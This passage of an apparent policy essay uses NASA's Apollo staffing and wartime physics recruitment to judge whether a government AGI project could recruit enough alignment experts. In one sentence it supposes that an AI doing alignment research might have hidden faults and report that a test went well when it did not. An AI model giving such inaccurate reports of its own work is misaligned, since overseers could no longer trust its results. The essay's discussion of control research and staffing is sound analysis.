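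Some of Langley's senior staff did not want to work on the project. One division chief warned a younger engineer that crewed spaceflight was a fad and that joining would damage his career. Being in government early gave Langley's staff the chance to join, but many of the most experienced preferred to keep studying aircraft.

The group moved fast at first. It briefed 40 companies on November 7, sent specifications to 20 of them ten days later, and received 11 proposals by December 11. On January 9, 1959, three months after Glennan's approval, NASA chose the McDonnell Aircraft Corporation to build the capsule. NASA credits the earlier studies for how quickly the engineers wrote the specifications.

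The staff figures come from *Personnel Growth*, an appendix to an official history.

| Date | Total staff | Of whom scientists and engineers |
|---|---:|---:|
| October 1958 | 45 | 35 |
| December 1959 | 508 | 266 |
| December 1960 | 668 | 329 |
| June 1961 | 794 | 354 |
| December 1961 | 1,152 | 470 |
| June 1962 | 1,786 | 799 |
| December 1962 | 2,392 | 1,254 |
| June 1963 | 3,345 | 1,514 |

In the autumn of 1961 the group became the Manned Spacecraft Center and began moving to Houston. In the foreword to Dethloff's *Suddenly, Tomorrow Came* (1993), Donald Slayton, one of the first astronauts, remembered the original group as a small cadre of about 300 former NACA and Canadian staff. But at least three-quarters of the center's scientists and engineers in June 1963 had joined in the two years since President Kennedy proposed the Moon landing. Even the part of Apollo that the government ran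 with its own staff relied mostly on late recruits.

These figures offer little support for the speed claim. The Space Task Group had 508 people fourteen months after it started, and the Radiation Laboratory, which began with no government staff, had 450 after about the same time. NASA did benefit from its head start when it chose a contractor in three months, which would have been much harder for a group that still had to work out what to build.

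NASA drew its new staff from different places than the wartime laboratories had. Levine's *Managing NASA in the Apollo Era* (1982) reports that about 40 percent of the scientists and engineers NASA hired in 1961–62 came from other parts of the federal government, 32 percent from industry and 24 percent from colleges and universities. Nearly all the university hires were graduating students. Established academics, who had filled the senior posts at MIT and Los Alamos, made up less than 2 percent. By 1963–64 industry had become the largest source, with 41 percent. NASA also had unusual freedom in choosing among applicants. From 1962 the Civil Service Commission, which oversaw federal hiring, let NASA run its own examination for technical posts, and NASA staff graded the answers and wrote much of the content.

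### Excepted positions

NASA's leaders feared losing the experts they had inherited from NACA, which had not been able to match industry pay since the end of the Second World War. Between January 1955 and early 1960, NACA and then NASA lost more than 250 experienced staff to industry, with a median of eleven years' service. Three companies hired 73 of them. The median raise for those who moved was only $1,000 to $3,000 a year, when the top civil service grade paid less than $19,000. Many of these companies depended on federal contracts, so the government was often paying the higher salaries anyway.

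The remedy was the excepted position, a post that an agency head could fill and pay outside the normal civil service rules. Normally an agency had to assign each job a grade, which determined its salary. Congress had allowed a few exceptions for scientists since 1947, and gave NACA ten in 1949, mainly to attract people from outside. NACA's leaders decided to use theirs for existing staff. They reasoned that anyone they could recruit would probably be less able than their own section heads, many of whom would resign if a weaker newcomer earned more.

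The Space Act of 1958 gave NASA's administrator 260 excepted positions. He could create a post, choose the person and set a salary of up to $19,000, or $21,000 for ten of them. On the day NASA opened, the Comptroller General, the government's chief auditor, ruled that the special posts NACA already had counted toward the 260, so NASA gained fewer new ones than Congress had apparently intended.

Congress raised the limit to 290 in June 1960 to make room for von Braun's senior staff, and to 425 in October 1961 for the Moon landing. NASA could fill no more than 355 of the 425 posts before March 1962, and no more than 390 before July. In October 1962 James Webb, who had succeeded Glennan, asked for 750. The Bureau of the Budget, which controlled agencies' requests to Congress, refused nine months later. It told NASA to apply to the Civil Service Commission instead, because a 1962 law had removed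 the cap on the number of senior scientific posts the commission could approve.

NASA did so, and by mid-1966 it had just over 700 people in posts at this level, close to the number Webb had wanted. But the commission became harder to persuade. In August its chairman wrote to Webb that he could not see why an agency whose program was hardly changing needed ever more senior people. NASA's own offices also began to treat their excepted positions as a permanent allotment. Webb and his deputies held a few positions back so they could quickly hire executives from outside.

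This gives the access claim some support. Although Apollo had a presidential deadline and a large budget, its managers still had to bargain with three other bodies over a few hundred salaries. But excepted positions rarely made up more than 2 percent of NASA's staff. A government that wanted a small group of alignment experts would need only a few such posts, and could get the legal authority for them before it had anyone to appoint.

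### Executives and officers from outside

The most important outside executive was George Mueller, who took charge of human spaceflight in 1963. His predecessor, Brainerd Holmes, had quarreled with Webb over whether to take money from other programs for the Moon landing, and went back to industry. Webb first offered the job to Ruben Mettler, the president of a company that helped the Air Force manage its missiles. *Chariots for Apollo*, the official history of the spacecraft, says Mettler declined and recommended Mueller, his vice president for research and development. Mueller had worked on the Minuteman missile and had studied several of NASA's problems as a contractor, so he already knew a good deal about the agency.

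Mueller then asked for Samuel Phillips, an Air Force general who had worked on Minuteman, to help apply that program's management methods to Apollo. Phillips brought about 20 officers with him and ran the Apollo program from 1964 to 1969. According to *Managing Saturn*, a chapter of the rocket's official history, the Air Force sent another 42 officers to middle-ranking posts across NASA in the autumn of 1964.

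These officers joined NASA late, but they had been in government for years. Under an agreement that President Eisenhower approved in 1959, the armed forces lent officers to NASA for three years at a time, and NASA paid their salaries. Their number rose from 77 at the end of 1960 to 323 at the end of 1966. They had experience with large missile projects, which NACA's researchers lacked, and they did not count toward the limit on NASA's own staff. Many resigned their commissions after their tour and went to work for industry, so the armed forces tended to lose the good ones permanently. An AGI project could borrow alignment experts in the same way from any agency that already employed some, so an expert need not guess correctly which agency will run the project.

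Managers from industry did not always settle in. Robert Young came from the rocket manufacturer Aerojet General to run Marshall's dealings with industry, and went back after about a year. He gave personal reasons, but some colleagues thought he had trouble adjusting to Marshall. Managers from private firms had to clear many decisions with both von Braun and Washington, and found that subordinates at Marshall routinely disagreed with the boss in large meetings. In the foreword to Rosholt's *An Administrative History of NASA, 1958-1963* (1966), Webb complained that the book did not reflect how hard it had been to bring in senior executives from different backgrounds and fit them into the organization.

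### In-house competence

Webb's policy was to give about nine-tenths of NASA's work to contractors. NASA's own staff still had to decide what to order and judge whether the companies had delivered it. That work includes writing specifications, choosing between bids, and noticing when a contractor's design or test is wrong. In the strongest cases, the staff could also take over a contractor's work and finish it themselves.

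Von Braun thought that engineers could keep this skill only by continuing to build, which he called keeping their hands dirty. His team had designed and built rockets in its own workshops in Germany and for the Army, and at Marshall it made the first stage of the early Saturn I. The Saturn V Moon rocket was far too big for that. In 1962 von Braun reorganized the center around managing contractors, a change that one colleague remembered as painful for him. But he insisted that the laboratories keep some projects of their own, chosen to keep the engineers' knowledge up to date. He also followed the technical details himself. In 1967 he noticed a pressure reading in a weekly report on engine tests and wrote in the margin to ask whether it meant they could lower the pressure in one of the fuel tanks.

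In 1964 Earl Hilburn, a senior NASA official, studied why so many projects were late and over budget. He concluded that the largest cost increases came when NASA had not fully defined the work at the start. His figures, which Levine reproduces, show that Marshall's projects had slipped less on average than any other center's. Marshall's hands-on engineering experience may not be the reason, since the centers were managing different kinds of project. The two centers with the worst averages, Ames and Lewis, were old NACA laboratories with plenty of experienced staff, so years of government research evidently did not make someone good at supervising companies.

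### Bellcomm, General Electric and Boeing

Besides the companies that built its rockets and spacecraft, NASA hired contractors to support its own staff, often inside NASA buildings. These support contractors cleaned offices and guarded gates, but they also programmed computers, ran test equipment and advised on engineering.

| Date | Government staff | Support contract staff |
|---|---:|---:|
| June 1962 | 23,511 | 3,525 |
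| June 1963 | 29,488 | 6,758 |
| June 1964 | 31,957 | 10,200 |
| June 1966 | 35,708 | 26,962 |
| June 1967 | 35,860 | 29,267 |
| November 1967 | 34,281 | 33,768 |
| May 1968 | 33,202 | 31,511 |

By Levine's figures, the support staff grew almost tenfold in just over five years, while the government staff grew by less than half. The two were nearly equal in size in November 1967, but support work included jobs such as mowing lawns, which NASA could contract out without losing control of the Moon program. In 1968 Langley had about 4,200 civil servants and only 450 support contractors, while the newer centers that ran Apollo relied on contractors much more.

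Three engineering contracts caused most of the argument. In March 1962, at Webb's request, the telephone company AT&T set up a subsidiary called Bellcomm, which worked only for NASA and never had more than 200 staff. Its engineers analyzed missions and wrote specifications for headquarters. Robert Seamans, NASA's general manager, later said he had wanted to do this work inside the agency, but he could not recruit people of the right caliber and the Bureau of the Budget would not give him enough posts for them. This seems to me the best evidence for the access claim in the Apollo story, although NASA got around the problem by contracting the work out.

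General Electric had a much larger contract, worth $670 million by mid-1968. Its engineers built the equipment that tested the spacecraft before launch. Headquarters also wanted them to check the reliability of parts and help ensure that the rocket and spacecraft would fit and work together. In 1967, after the Apollo 1 fire, Boeing took on the related job of checking the whole vehicle and preparing material for the reviews before each launch. NASA gave Boeing this work because the agency had no time to build up its own staff.

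The centers resented a contractor telling them how to assemble their vehicles. One General Electric manager recalled in *Chariots for Apollo* that people in Houston "considered us Headquarters spies". The Apollo office there warned the company, in capital letters, to do nothing without an approved work order. Bellcomm had a similar reception when it started planning routes to the Moon. John Mayer of the Houston center objected that his own group had been doing this for two years. Bellcomm also sometimes gave headquarters out-of-date information, which the centers then had to correct.

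Some of this was a quarrel over territory, but Mayer's group also did the same calculations itself and could see that the contractor's information was wrong. Nobody in Houston objected to General Electric's work on reliability and quality, because the centers had too few people of their own in those areas and wanted help.

### The dispute over dependence

The Kennedy administration was already worried about contractors before most of this growth. In April 1962 Budget Director David Bell sent Kennedy the Bureau of the Budget's *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development* (1962), usually known as the Bell report. Federal spending on research and development had risen from about $100 million a year in the late 1930s to more than $10 billion, and over 80 percent of the work was now done outside the government. Bell and his colleagues, including Webb, thought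 contracting out the work was the best way to make rapid progress and should continue.

The report also said that control of the programs had to stay with full-time officials who answered to the President and Congress and were good enough to weigh specialists' advice, decide what work to do and at what cost, and evaluate the results. It warned that the government's own laboratories were losing this ability, partly because contractors kept hiring away their best people. Its remedies were better pay, less supervision of laboratory directors, and more challenging work. The last remedy resembles von Braun's rule and matters for early placement, because a technical expert who spends years in an agency waiting for a project, with nothing difficult to do, may be a worse judge of contractors by the time it starts.

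NASA argued that its support contracts respected the limit because contractors advised and civil servants made the decisions. The contracts barred Bellcomm and General Electric from supplying most of the hardware they advised on, and NASA said it reopened support contracts to competition so that no company could take the work for granted. It also argued that it could not have hired enough civil servants for Apollo in time, and would have had to dismiss many of them a few years later. The staffing argument had some merit. *Between a Rocket and a Hard Place*, a history of Marshall, notes that in 1963 the center expected to add 2,000 civil servants within two years. It added far fewer, and still had to cut back when Apollo's funding fell.

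Critics in Congress, the government's audit office and the federal employees' union were not satisfied. Some suspected that NASA was using contractors to get around limits on staff size, and Webb had more or less admitted this in letters to the budget director. Levine largely accepts NASA's defense, and rejects one critic's charge that Bellcomm had in effect supplied the reasons for choosing lunar orbit rendezvous, the method by which Apollo reached the Moon's surface. But he thinks it odd that NASA hired outsiders to evaluate and review its work, since those are the functions an agency would most want to keep. By 1969 Bellcomm had also outlived its original purpose and was helping to plan what NASA should do after Apollo.

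I think the defense answers only half of the objection. NASA's officials did make the final decisions, but they could do so and still have to rely on contractors for the facts. The evidence that this happened comes from Gilruth. At the end of 1968, about seven months before the first landing, Mueller asked the directors of the three centers that ran Apollo whether they could phase out their engineering support contracts. Gilruth accepted that a purely government staff had been out of the question, but he thought his own center should have had more engineers and said he had asked for them from time to time. He wrote that the center was very weak in analyzing how whole systems behave and probably depended too much on three companies to run mission control. It had also developed "practically no engineering competence in the field of Reliability and Quality Assurance."

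Boeing's engineers searched the spacecraft's wiring for sneak circuits, which are unintended paths that can carry current to the wrong place. Gilruth said his staff had always thought someone should do this analysis, but nobody had been available. He was also sure the center would need outside engineers for several more years. This dependence did not prevent the successful landing in July 1969, but it meant the center had few people who could judge a contractor's assurances in the fields most concerned with preventing failures.

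### The case for a small core

Apollo is clearer evidence than either wartime program for having a core of experts in government before a program starts. The 45 people who began the Space Task Group were a tiny fraction of those who eventually worked on Apollo. Many of them had thought about the problem for years, so they knew enough to say what they wanted and could write a plan and choose a contractor within months. Without such people, the government would probably have had to ask the companies what to buy.

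Gilruth's group, however, worked together in a laboratory with wind tunnels and rockets, and had thousands of colleagues to call on when they needed more staff. Nobody had placed them in scattered agencies in case a space program came along. A lone alignment expert in a federal department would have none of these resources. The nearest equivalent would be a government laboratory that tests AI systems and does its own alignment research, so that its staff keep doing technical work whether or not a project ever begins. It would also have to pay enough to keep them, since NACA's experience suggests that people placed early may have left for a contractor by the time the government needs them.

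The core would also need the right specialists. NASA's early staff were excellent at aerodynamics and rockets, but ten years later Gilruth found that his center lacked skill in reliability. An AGI project whose government staff were all experts at training large models could make the same mistake. The staff might write a good contract for building the system, but then depend on the company that built it, or on another company, to tell them whether it was safe.

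## How many suitable experts there were, then and now

The Radiation Laboratory and Los Alamos both filled their posts, but we can't infer much about the supply claim from that until we know how many physicists they had to choose from. If a laboratory needed one physicist in a hundred, its success is weak evidence that a project could recruit one alignment researcher in three.

### American physicists around 1940

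We can estimate the number of American physicists in 1940 by starting with doctorates. Just before the war, American universities awarded about 150 a year in physics. Twenty years at that rate would give 3,000, but they awarded fewer in the 1920s, so a reasonable low estimate is 2,000. Many people without doctorates also did physics in industrial laboratories or taught it in small colleges. If there were as many of them as doctorate holders, the total was about 4,000.

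Refugees from Europe hardly change this estimate. Einstein, Fermi and more than a hundred other leading physicists found refuge in the United States, according to the American Institute of Physics. The institute thinks American physics would have equaled any other country's by 1940 even without them. In 1939, physicists in the United States published almost twice as many papers on nuclear fission as those in any other country.

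The Radiation Laboratory had 1,189 scientists and engineers at its peak in 1945. Most were physicists, but the recruits also included astronomers, physiologists and musicians. If half to two-thirds were physicists, the laboratory had 600 to 800 of them. The number of physicists on the bomb project is harder to estimate because they were spread over several sites, among many more chemists, engineers and technicians. Los Alamos had a scientific staff about the same size as the Radiation Laboratory's, with a larger share of chemists and metallurgists. A rough guess for all the sites is 500 to 900 physicists.

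| | Lowest share | Middle | Highest share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| American physicists in 1940 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| At the Radiation Laboratory | 600 (15%) | 700 (23%) | 800 (40%) |
| On the bomb | 500 (13%) | 700 (23%) | 900 (45%) |
| Both together | 1,100 (28%) | 1,400 (47%) | 1,700 (85%) |

The highest figures are hard to believe, since sonar and rocket projects also needed physicists, and some physicists had to keep teaching. All the percentages are somewhat too high, because many of the 1945 staff were still students in 1940, and a few people, like Robert Bacher, worked on both programs. The two programs together probably took between a quarter and a half of the country's physicists.

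Both laboratories needed far fewer scientists at the start. The 30 physicists at MIT's Radiation Laboratory in December 1940 were about 1 percent of the middle estimate of the field's size, and the 100 scientists Oppenheimer first planned for at Los Alamos would have been about 3 percent. So the Radiation Laboratory's fast start shows what a program can do when it needs a very small part of a field. Los Alamos also needed only a small part, but by then other war projects employed most of the physicists on Oppenheimer's list.

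The supply of physicists showed signs of strain early on. Science News' *U. S. Calls for Physicists Needed in Defense Program* (1940) appeared on November 23, twelve days after the Radiation Laboratory's first group meeting. By September 1942 the War Manpower Commission was issuing a bulletin on the subject, *Personnel situation in physics* (1942). War work also reduced the supply of new physicists. The number of doctorates fell steeply during the war, then rose to about 500 a year by 1951. In effect, the wartime programs used up physicists faster than the universities could train them. A country can sustain that for a few years if it starts with a few thousand physicists.

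### The National Roster

In the summer of 1940, the government realized that it had no organized source of information about the country's specialists, according to *O Cadastro Americano do Pessoal Científico e Especializado*, a wartime account in Portuguese. It responded by creating the National Roster of Scientific and Specialized Personnel, which the Civil Service Commission and the National Resources Planning Board ran jointly. The director was Leonard Carmichael, the president of Tufts College. His staff sent out questionnaires and recorded people's addresses and qualifications on punched cards, which machines could sort. They also surveyed the staff and equipment of colleges and universities, according to *The National Roster* (2021), a digitized wartime chart of the organization.

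The Roster came too late for the first radar recruits. It was still unfinished in August 1940, when Science News ran the headline *Great Roster of Scientists and Experts Now in Making* (1940). On January 16, 1941, Roosevelt wrote to Carmichael, thanking him for a copy of the questionnaire and praising the way he was building the index (Swann Galleries later offered the letter for sale). By then the Radiation Laboratory, which had recruited through personal contacts, had a radar working on its roof.

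Los Alamos did get some use out of the Roster, a government register. From late 1943, a Roster official toured universities on the laboratory's behalf. So recruiters relied on acquaintances to find leaders and got help from the Roster when they needed many younger people.

After the war, the National Science Foundation kept a similar register. Barisch (1964), in *Some results of the 1962 physics roster*, wrote that the register was originally meant to provide a pool of skilled people for national emergencies but had become more valuable as a source of statistics.

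The United States has no such register for AI. LawAI, a legal research group, looked for one while preparing *Building AI Surge Capacity*, its 2025 report on how the government could bring in experts during an AI emergency. Officials told the group that the government has no full database of its own cleared AI security specialists. The only lists outside government are unofficial, and companies are reluctant to reveal who works on what. A well-connected alignment researcher could probably name most of the senior people from memory. As in 1943, a list would be more useful for finding people the recruiters had never met.

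### Aerospace engineers around 1960

NASA had many more people to choose from. American colleges awarded 159,600 bachelor's degrees in engineering from 1946 to 1950, more than in the fifteen years from 1926 to 1940. The 1,514 scientists and engineers at the Manned Spacecraft Center in June 1963 equaled less than 1 percent of those five graduating classes.

Apollo's contractors needed far more. At the peak, about 400,000 people worked on NASA's programs. If one in five was a scientist or engineer, which is only an assumption, that is 80,000, half as many as graduated in those five years. Including earlier and later graduates, though, the country had several hundred thousand engineers. Only some of them knew aircraft or missiles, but the companies that won Apollo contracts already employed many who did and could move them from military work.

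NASA was short of specialists in some areas, such as reliability, and of people willing to work for a government salary. But it did not face a general shortage of engineers, so Apollo is weak evidence about a field with only about a thousand people.

### Exact skill, related skill and the ability to teach

Few physicists or engineers could do the job when they arrived, so counting them all doesn't show how many suitable experts there were. We need to distinguish people who already have the exact skill needed, people with a related skill who can learn it, and people who can train others.

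At the Radiation Laboratory, Edward Bowen had the exact skill needed and could teach it. Nearly everyone else had a related skill, usually from working on cyclotrons.

No one had designed an atomic bomb before the bomb project, so it could not hire anyone with that experience. In April 1943 Robert Serber, a theorist who had worked with Oppenheimer at Berkeley, gave the new arrivals at Los Alamos five lectures on what was known about how to build an atomic bomb. The listeners were mostly physicists who could follow the calculations and improve on them. DuPont's chemical engineers learned from the Chicago physicists in much the same way.

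Of the three programs, only NASA started with many people who had nearly the exact skill it needed, on von Braun's and Gilruth's teams. These engineers could train the new graduates NASA hired, while recruits from aircraft and missile companies needed less training.

The three programs needed a few people who understood the problem and many others with enough background to learn quickly, rather than a large supply of ready-made specialists. This weakens the usual supply claim, since a project could have more alignment specialists after a year than existed when it began. But it also means that the number of specialists can seem sufficient even when too few of them can teach newcomers.

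### How many people work on alignment

The most detailed recent count is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). McAleese estimated that the equivalent of 604 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, at 67 organizations worldwide. Technical AI safety is a little broader than alignment, since it also includes testing models for dangerous abilities. About 500 more people worked on policy, advocacy and other nontechnical matters. McAleese looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then made an intuitive guess for each organization.

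The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had the largest technical team on the list, with 50 people. Anthropic had 40, the independent evaluator METR had 31, Google DeepMind had 30 and OpenAI had 15. The institute's nearest American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the federal government. LawAI put the center's staff at slightly over 20, including specialists in cybersecurity and biology.

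McAleese's figures for the companies are probably too low. One reader replied that DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Another noticed that the new count gave higher estimates for earlier years than McAleese's first count in 2022, and suggested that the true number for 2025 might be 50 to 100 percent higher than the new count. McAleese answered that a change of method explained part of the revision, but agreed that the count left out many people who spend only some of their time on safety.

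A later count of company staff was much higher. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column from March 2026, put the number of full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI at about 373, or 3.4 percent of their more than 11,000 employees, as reported in *Safety's rounding error*. OpenAI alone had about 200 of them, thirteen times McAleese's figure. Six months of hiring cannot explain that difference. Olson did not define a safety role, so the tally may include people who write usage policies or deal with abusive customers, who would be little help in deciding whether a new model is aligned.

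McAleese found that the technical workforce had been growing by about 21 percent a year. At that rate, the September 2025 count of 604 people would rise to about 770 by December 2026. If the true number was 1.5 times the count, there are about 1,150 people today, and if it was double, there are about 1,500.

### A project that wants 100, 300 or 1,000

Not all of these people could join an American project. Some work in Britain, Canada or China, and many of those in the United States are not citizens, which usually rules them out of secret work. Nobody seems to know how many are eligible, so the last column below is half of the middle estimate, by assumption.

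| Alignment experts wanted | Of 770 | Of 1,150 | Of 1,500 | Of 575 eligible |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 13% | 9% | 7% | 17% |
| 300 | 39% | 26% | 20% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 130% | 87% | 67% | 174% |

To recruit 100 experts, a project would need about one in six of those eligible. That is a much larger share than the Radiation Laboratory needed at its start, but smaller than the share either wartime program eventually took under the middle estimates. One hundred may be a realistic number, since Aschenbrenner forecasts a core team of a few hundred researchers, most of whom would presumably be building the system.

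To get 300 experts, the project would have to recruit half of those eligible, which is about the share of American physicists that the radar and atomic bomb programs together recruited. Those programs had years to reach that level, and a world war helped them persuade people to join. A project that wanted 1,000 could not find enough existing specialists and would have to train most of its recruits.

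These percentages hold only if everyone who is asked accepts. Oppenheimer got 15 of the 33 physicists he tried to recruit. At the same rate, a project would have to approach 220 people to recruit 100, and 660 to recruit 300, which is more than the number assumed to be eligible. Alignment researchers might refuse more often, since some of them think nobody should build AGI yet.

The government could avoid most of this by taking over companies. If a government project absorbed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, it would get nearly all of Olson's 373 safety staff without recruiting anyone, although it might have to leave out the foreign citizens. The government couldn't have done this with physicists in 1940, because they were scattered over dozens of campuses. But the project would also have the companies' ratio of about thirty other employees to each safety specialist. If the government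 wanted more safety specialists, or experts of its own, it would have to recruit from a much smaller group of academics, nonprofit researchers and government testers.

### Who could be trained, and by whom

The number of people with a related skill is much larger. In 2019 the three leading machine-learning conferences accepted nine papers on AI safety. For 2026, an automated count found 999 accepted papers at the two conferences that had published their lists by then. Only 150 of the 954 papers with available full text had a traceable link to a safety organization or to one of the main funders of safety research, so most of the growth is coming from researchers whom a count of safety organizations would miss. These researchers are probably the closest modern equivalent of the cyclotron builders, though some of their papers are only loosely connected to the risks of AGI.

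Beginners are also plentiful. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people were expected to complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, roughly three times the 770 specialists implied by McAleese's count. Many of these programs accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants.

The field is short of people to supervise them. In late 2025 MATS, one of the largest of the fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who reported that organizations had too few senior researchers to mentor junior ones and so hired only the rare newcomers who could already work independently. A 2024 MATS study, *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, found that organizations growing from 10 to 30 people especially wanted good managers and communicators. A new government project would grow much faster than that.

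MATS's ratio of fellows to mentors gives an idea of how many teachers a large project would need. Its job advertisement *Program Talent Manager* describes cohorts of more than 100 fellows and 50 mentors, about two fellows per mentor. At that ratio, 1,000 newcomers would need 500 mentors, about two-thirds of the 770 specialists. This estimate is pessimistic, because full-time supervisors could manage more than two people each. But even with six each, the project would need 167 senior researchers who were good at teaching, and the field may not have that many.

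### What the physicists had that alignment lacks

Physics in 1940 was a mature science. Bethe and Fermi might disagree about whether a particular design would work, but they used the same equations and could settle the question by calculation or measurement. A professor at Cornell could train students who would be useful at Los Alamos, because both places used the same physics.

Alignment has no agreed method. Some researchers study the inner workings of neural networks (interpretability). Others work on training methods, mathematical theories of what an agent is, or control, which means limiting the harm an AI could do even if it is not aligned. An expert in one of these may know little about the others, and may think they are a waste of time. The size of the field can therefore overstate how many experts are available for any one approach. In McAleese's list, the organizations working mainly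 on interpretability have 122 people, while those devoted to control have 11. If an AGI project relied on control, its supply of experienced people would be closer to 11, although some company and government researchers also work on it.

The lack of an agreed method also makes it harder to choose teachers. Newcomers to radar could learn from Bowen because his sets had detected ships and aircraft. Nobody has yet aligned an AGI, so a project would have to choose its senior experts partly on trust. If it chose badly, the 1,000 people they trained might be less useful than 50 trained in the right approach.

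AI may reduce the number of experts a project needs. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which discusses the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares, describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. Alignment researchers can use the same tools, and one who directs many AI agents could do experiments that once took a team. A project that might have wanted 300 experts could then manage with 100.

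That would ease the shortage of junior researchers far more than the shortage of senior ones. The people MATS interviewed thought automation was already raising the standard for human researchers. Someone must still decide which experiments are worth running and notice when an AI's results are wrong. In alignment, the AI doing the research may also have the faults the research is meant to find, so the project can't rely only on the AI's report that a test went well.

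This affects who should move into government early. MATS runs at least three cohorts a year, so someone who mentors in every cohort trains about six people annually. If that mentor leaves for a federal post with no research and no junior staff, the field loses those trainees, and a later project has fewer people to recruit. The loss would be much smaller if the post were in a government laboratory that took on newcomers, or if the person who moved had never trained researchers.

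## Whether latecomers could change the main decisions

A program can recruit experts and still ignore them. The influence claim is that people who join after launch find the main decisions already made. Testing it requires separating decisions about how to build something from decisions about what it is for and when to use it. In the bomb program and in Apollo, newcomers often changed the technical plan but had far less success changing the goals.

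### How implosion took over Los Alamos

In April 1943 Seth Neddermeyer, one of the first physicists at Los Alamos, proposed implosion as an alternative to the gun design. In his version, explosives would collapse a hollow ball of uranium or plutonium into a compact mass. According to a Department of Energy history, William Parsons, the Navy captain who ran the ordnance work, gave the idea low priority because the gun design seemed simple and familiar. Neddermeyer's small group fired its first test at Los Alamos on July 4, using TNT around steel cylinders.

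The idea gained support when John von Neumann, a Princeton mathematician, visited that autumn. He had worked on armor-piercing explosive charges, and he argued for much larger charges than Neddermeyer was using. The metal would then move inward so fast that stray neutrons would have little time to start the reaction early. It would also become denser, so less of it would be needed. The critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction, falls with the square of the density, so doubling the density cuts it to a quarter.

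On October 28 the laboratory's governing board decided to push work on implosion. Oppenheimer brought in the chemist George Kistiakowsky as an explosives consultant. Kistiakowsky joined the staff in February 1944 as Parsons's deputy and was managing the implosion work by April, partly because Parsons and Neddermeyer did not get along. But according to Hawkins and colleagues, the work's actual priority rose slowly because the ordnance engineers had organized everything around the gun. Early results were also discouraging. Photographs of collapsing cylinders showed jets of metal shooting ahead of the rest, and some people hoped the jets were an optical illusion.

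The laboratory dropped the plutonium gun on July 17, 1944, only after measurements had ruled it out. At that point, Hawkins and colleagues write, no experiment gave good reason to believe that any plutonium bomb was possible.

The new organization took effect in mid-August. Robert Bacher's division studied how the metal collapsed and designed the core, while Kistiakowsky's developed the explosives. Parsons remained in charge of the uranium gun and of turning both designs into usable weapons. The main hope was now the explosive lens, an arrangement of charges that reshapes a detonation much as a glass lens bends light. Setting off explosive at several points makes waves that spread outward and collide, which could cause jets. Lenses would merge these waves into a single one closing in on the center. People at Los Alamos had discussed lenses in 1943 but had been unable to develop them.

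In March 1945 Oppenheimer put six men, known as the Cowpuncher Committee, in overall charge of the implosion work. Bacher and Parsons had been at Los Alamos since 1943 and Kistiakowsky since early 1944. The other three, Samuel Allison, Hartley Rowe and the rocket scientist Charles Lauritsen, had become involved only around November 1944. The laboratory successfully tested an implosion bomb on July 16, 1945, eleven months after the reorganization.

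This is strong evidence that latecomers can do more than work out the details of other people's plans. Von Neumann never moved to Los Alamos, yet he changed its leaders' minds within weeks. But his argument alone did not redirect the laboratory, which changed course only after measurements showed beyond dispute that the existing plan had failed. Everyone also shared the goal of a working bomb. An alignment expert who joined late and proposed a better training method might have similar influence, provided that some test could show convincingly that the current method had failed.

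### Who decided how to use the bomb

Very few people helped decide the bomb's purpose. On October 9, 1941, Roosevelt restricted discussion of policy to himself, Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army Chief of Staff George Marshall, Bush and Conant. Bush and Conant were included because they had run war research since 1940. None of the physicists working on uranium belonged to the group.

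Officials discussed targets long before they had a bomb. In May 1943, when Los Alamos was weeks old, the committee that supervised General Groves considered using the bomb on the Japanese fleet. In August 1944 Groves gave Marshall a new timetable that had the first uranium bomb ready by August 1, 1945. According to the Department of Energy, the two men agreed that Germany might well have surrendered by then, which made Japan the probable target. Many of the scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb, and most of them had no part in these discussions.

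Roosevelt died on April 12, 1945. His successor, Harry Truman, now had the final say and was himself a latecomer. He had known almost nothing about the project and received his first full briefing on April 25. In early May, with Truman's approval, Stimson formed the Interim Committee to recommend how to use the bomb in the war and what to do about atomic energy afterwards. The Department of Energy's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb* lists Bush, Conant and Karl Compton among the members. All three had helped found the NDRC in 1940. The others were Ralph Bard of the Navy Department, William Clayton of the State Department, and James Byrnes, a former senator and Supreme Court justice whom Truman was about to make secretary of state.

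The committee met eight times starting May 9, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Byrnes attended as Truman's personal representative. He had learned about the bomb from Roosevelt but had done no work on it. On June 1, after hearing from executives of four companies that worked on the project, the committee adopted Byrnes's proposal to recommend that the United States use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible, without warning, against a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. Gosling records that Stimson briefed Truman on June 6. So a politician with a few weeks on the committee had at least as much effect on the decision as scientists who had worked on the bomb for years.

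Four scientists served on an advisory panel to the committee: Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton. At a meeting on May 31 they discussed whether a harmless demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender, and the committee later asked them to study the question. This gave them a chance to object to military use, but they declined it. In their June 16 answer, *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, they wrote that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and that scientists had no special competence in the political and military problems the bomb raised.

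The panel asked the government to tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it, and to invite their ideas on cooperation. The committee agreed that Truman should say something to the Soviets. On July 24, at the Potsdam conference, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, but he did not mention atomic energy or cooperation.

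Scientists had more say in choosing the target, but here too an official could overrule them. The Target Committee (1945) met in Oppenheimer's office at Los Alamos on May 10 and 11. Von Neumann and William Penney, a mathematician from the British Mission, attended, and both had joined the laboratory late. The committee put Kyoto, Japan's old capital, at the top of its list. Stimson removed the city because of its cultural importance and kept it off despite repeated requests from Groves.

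### Attempts to change the policy

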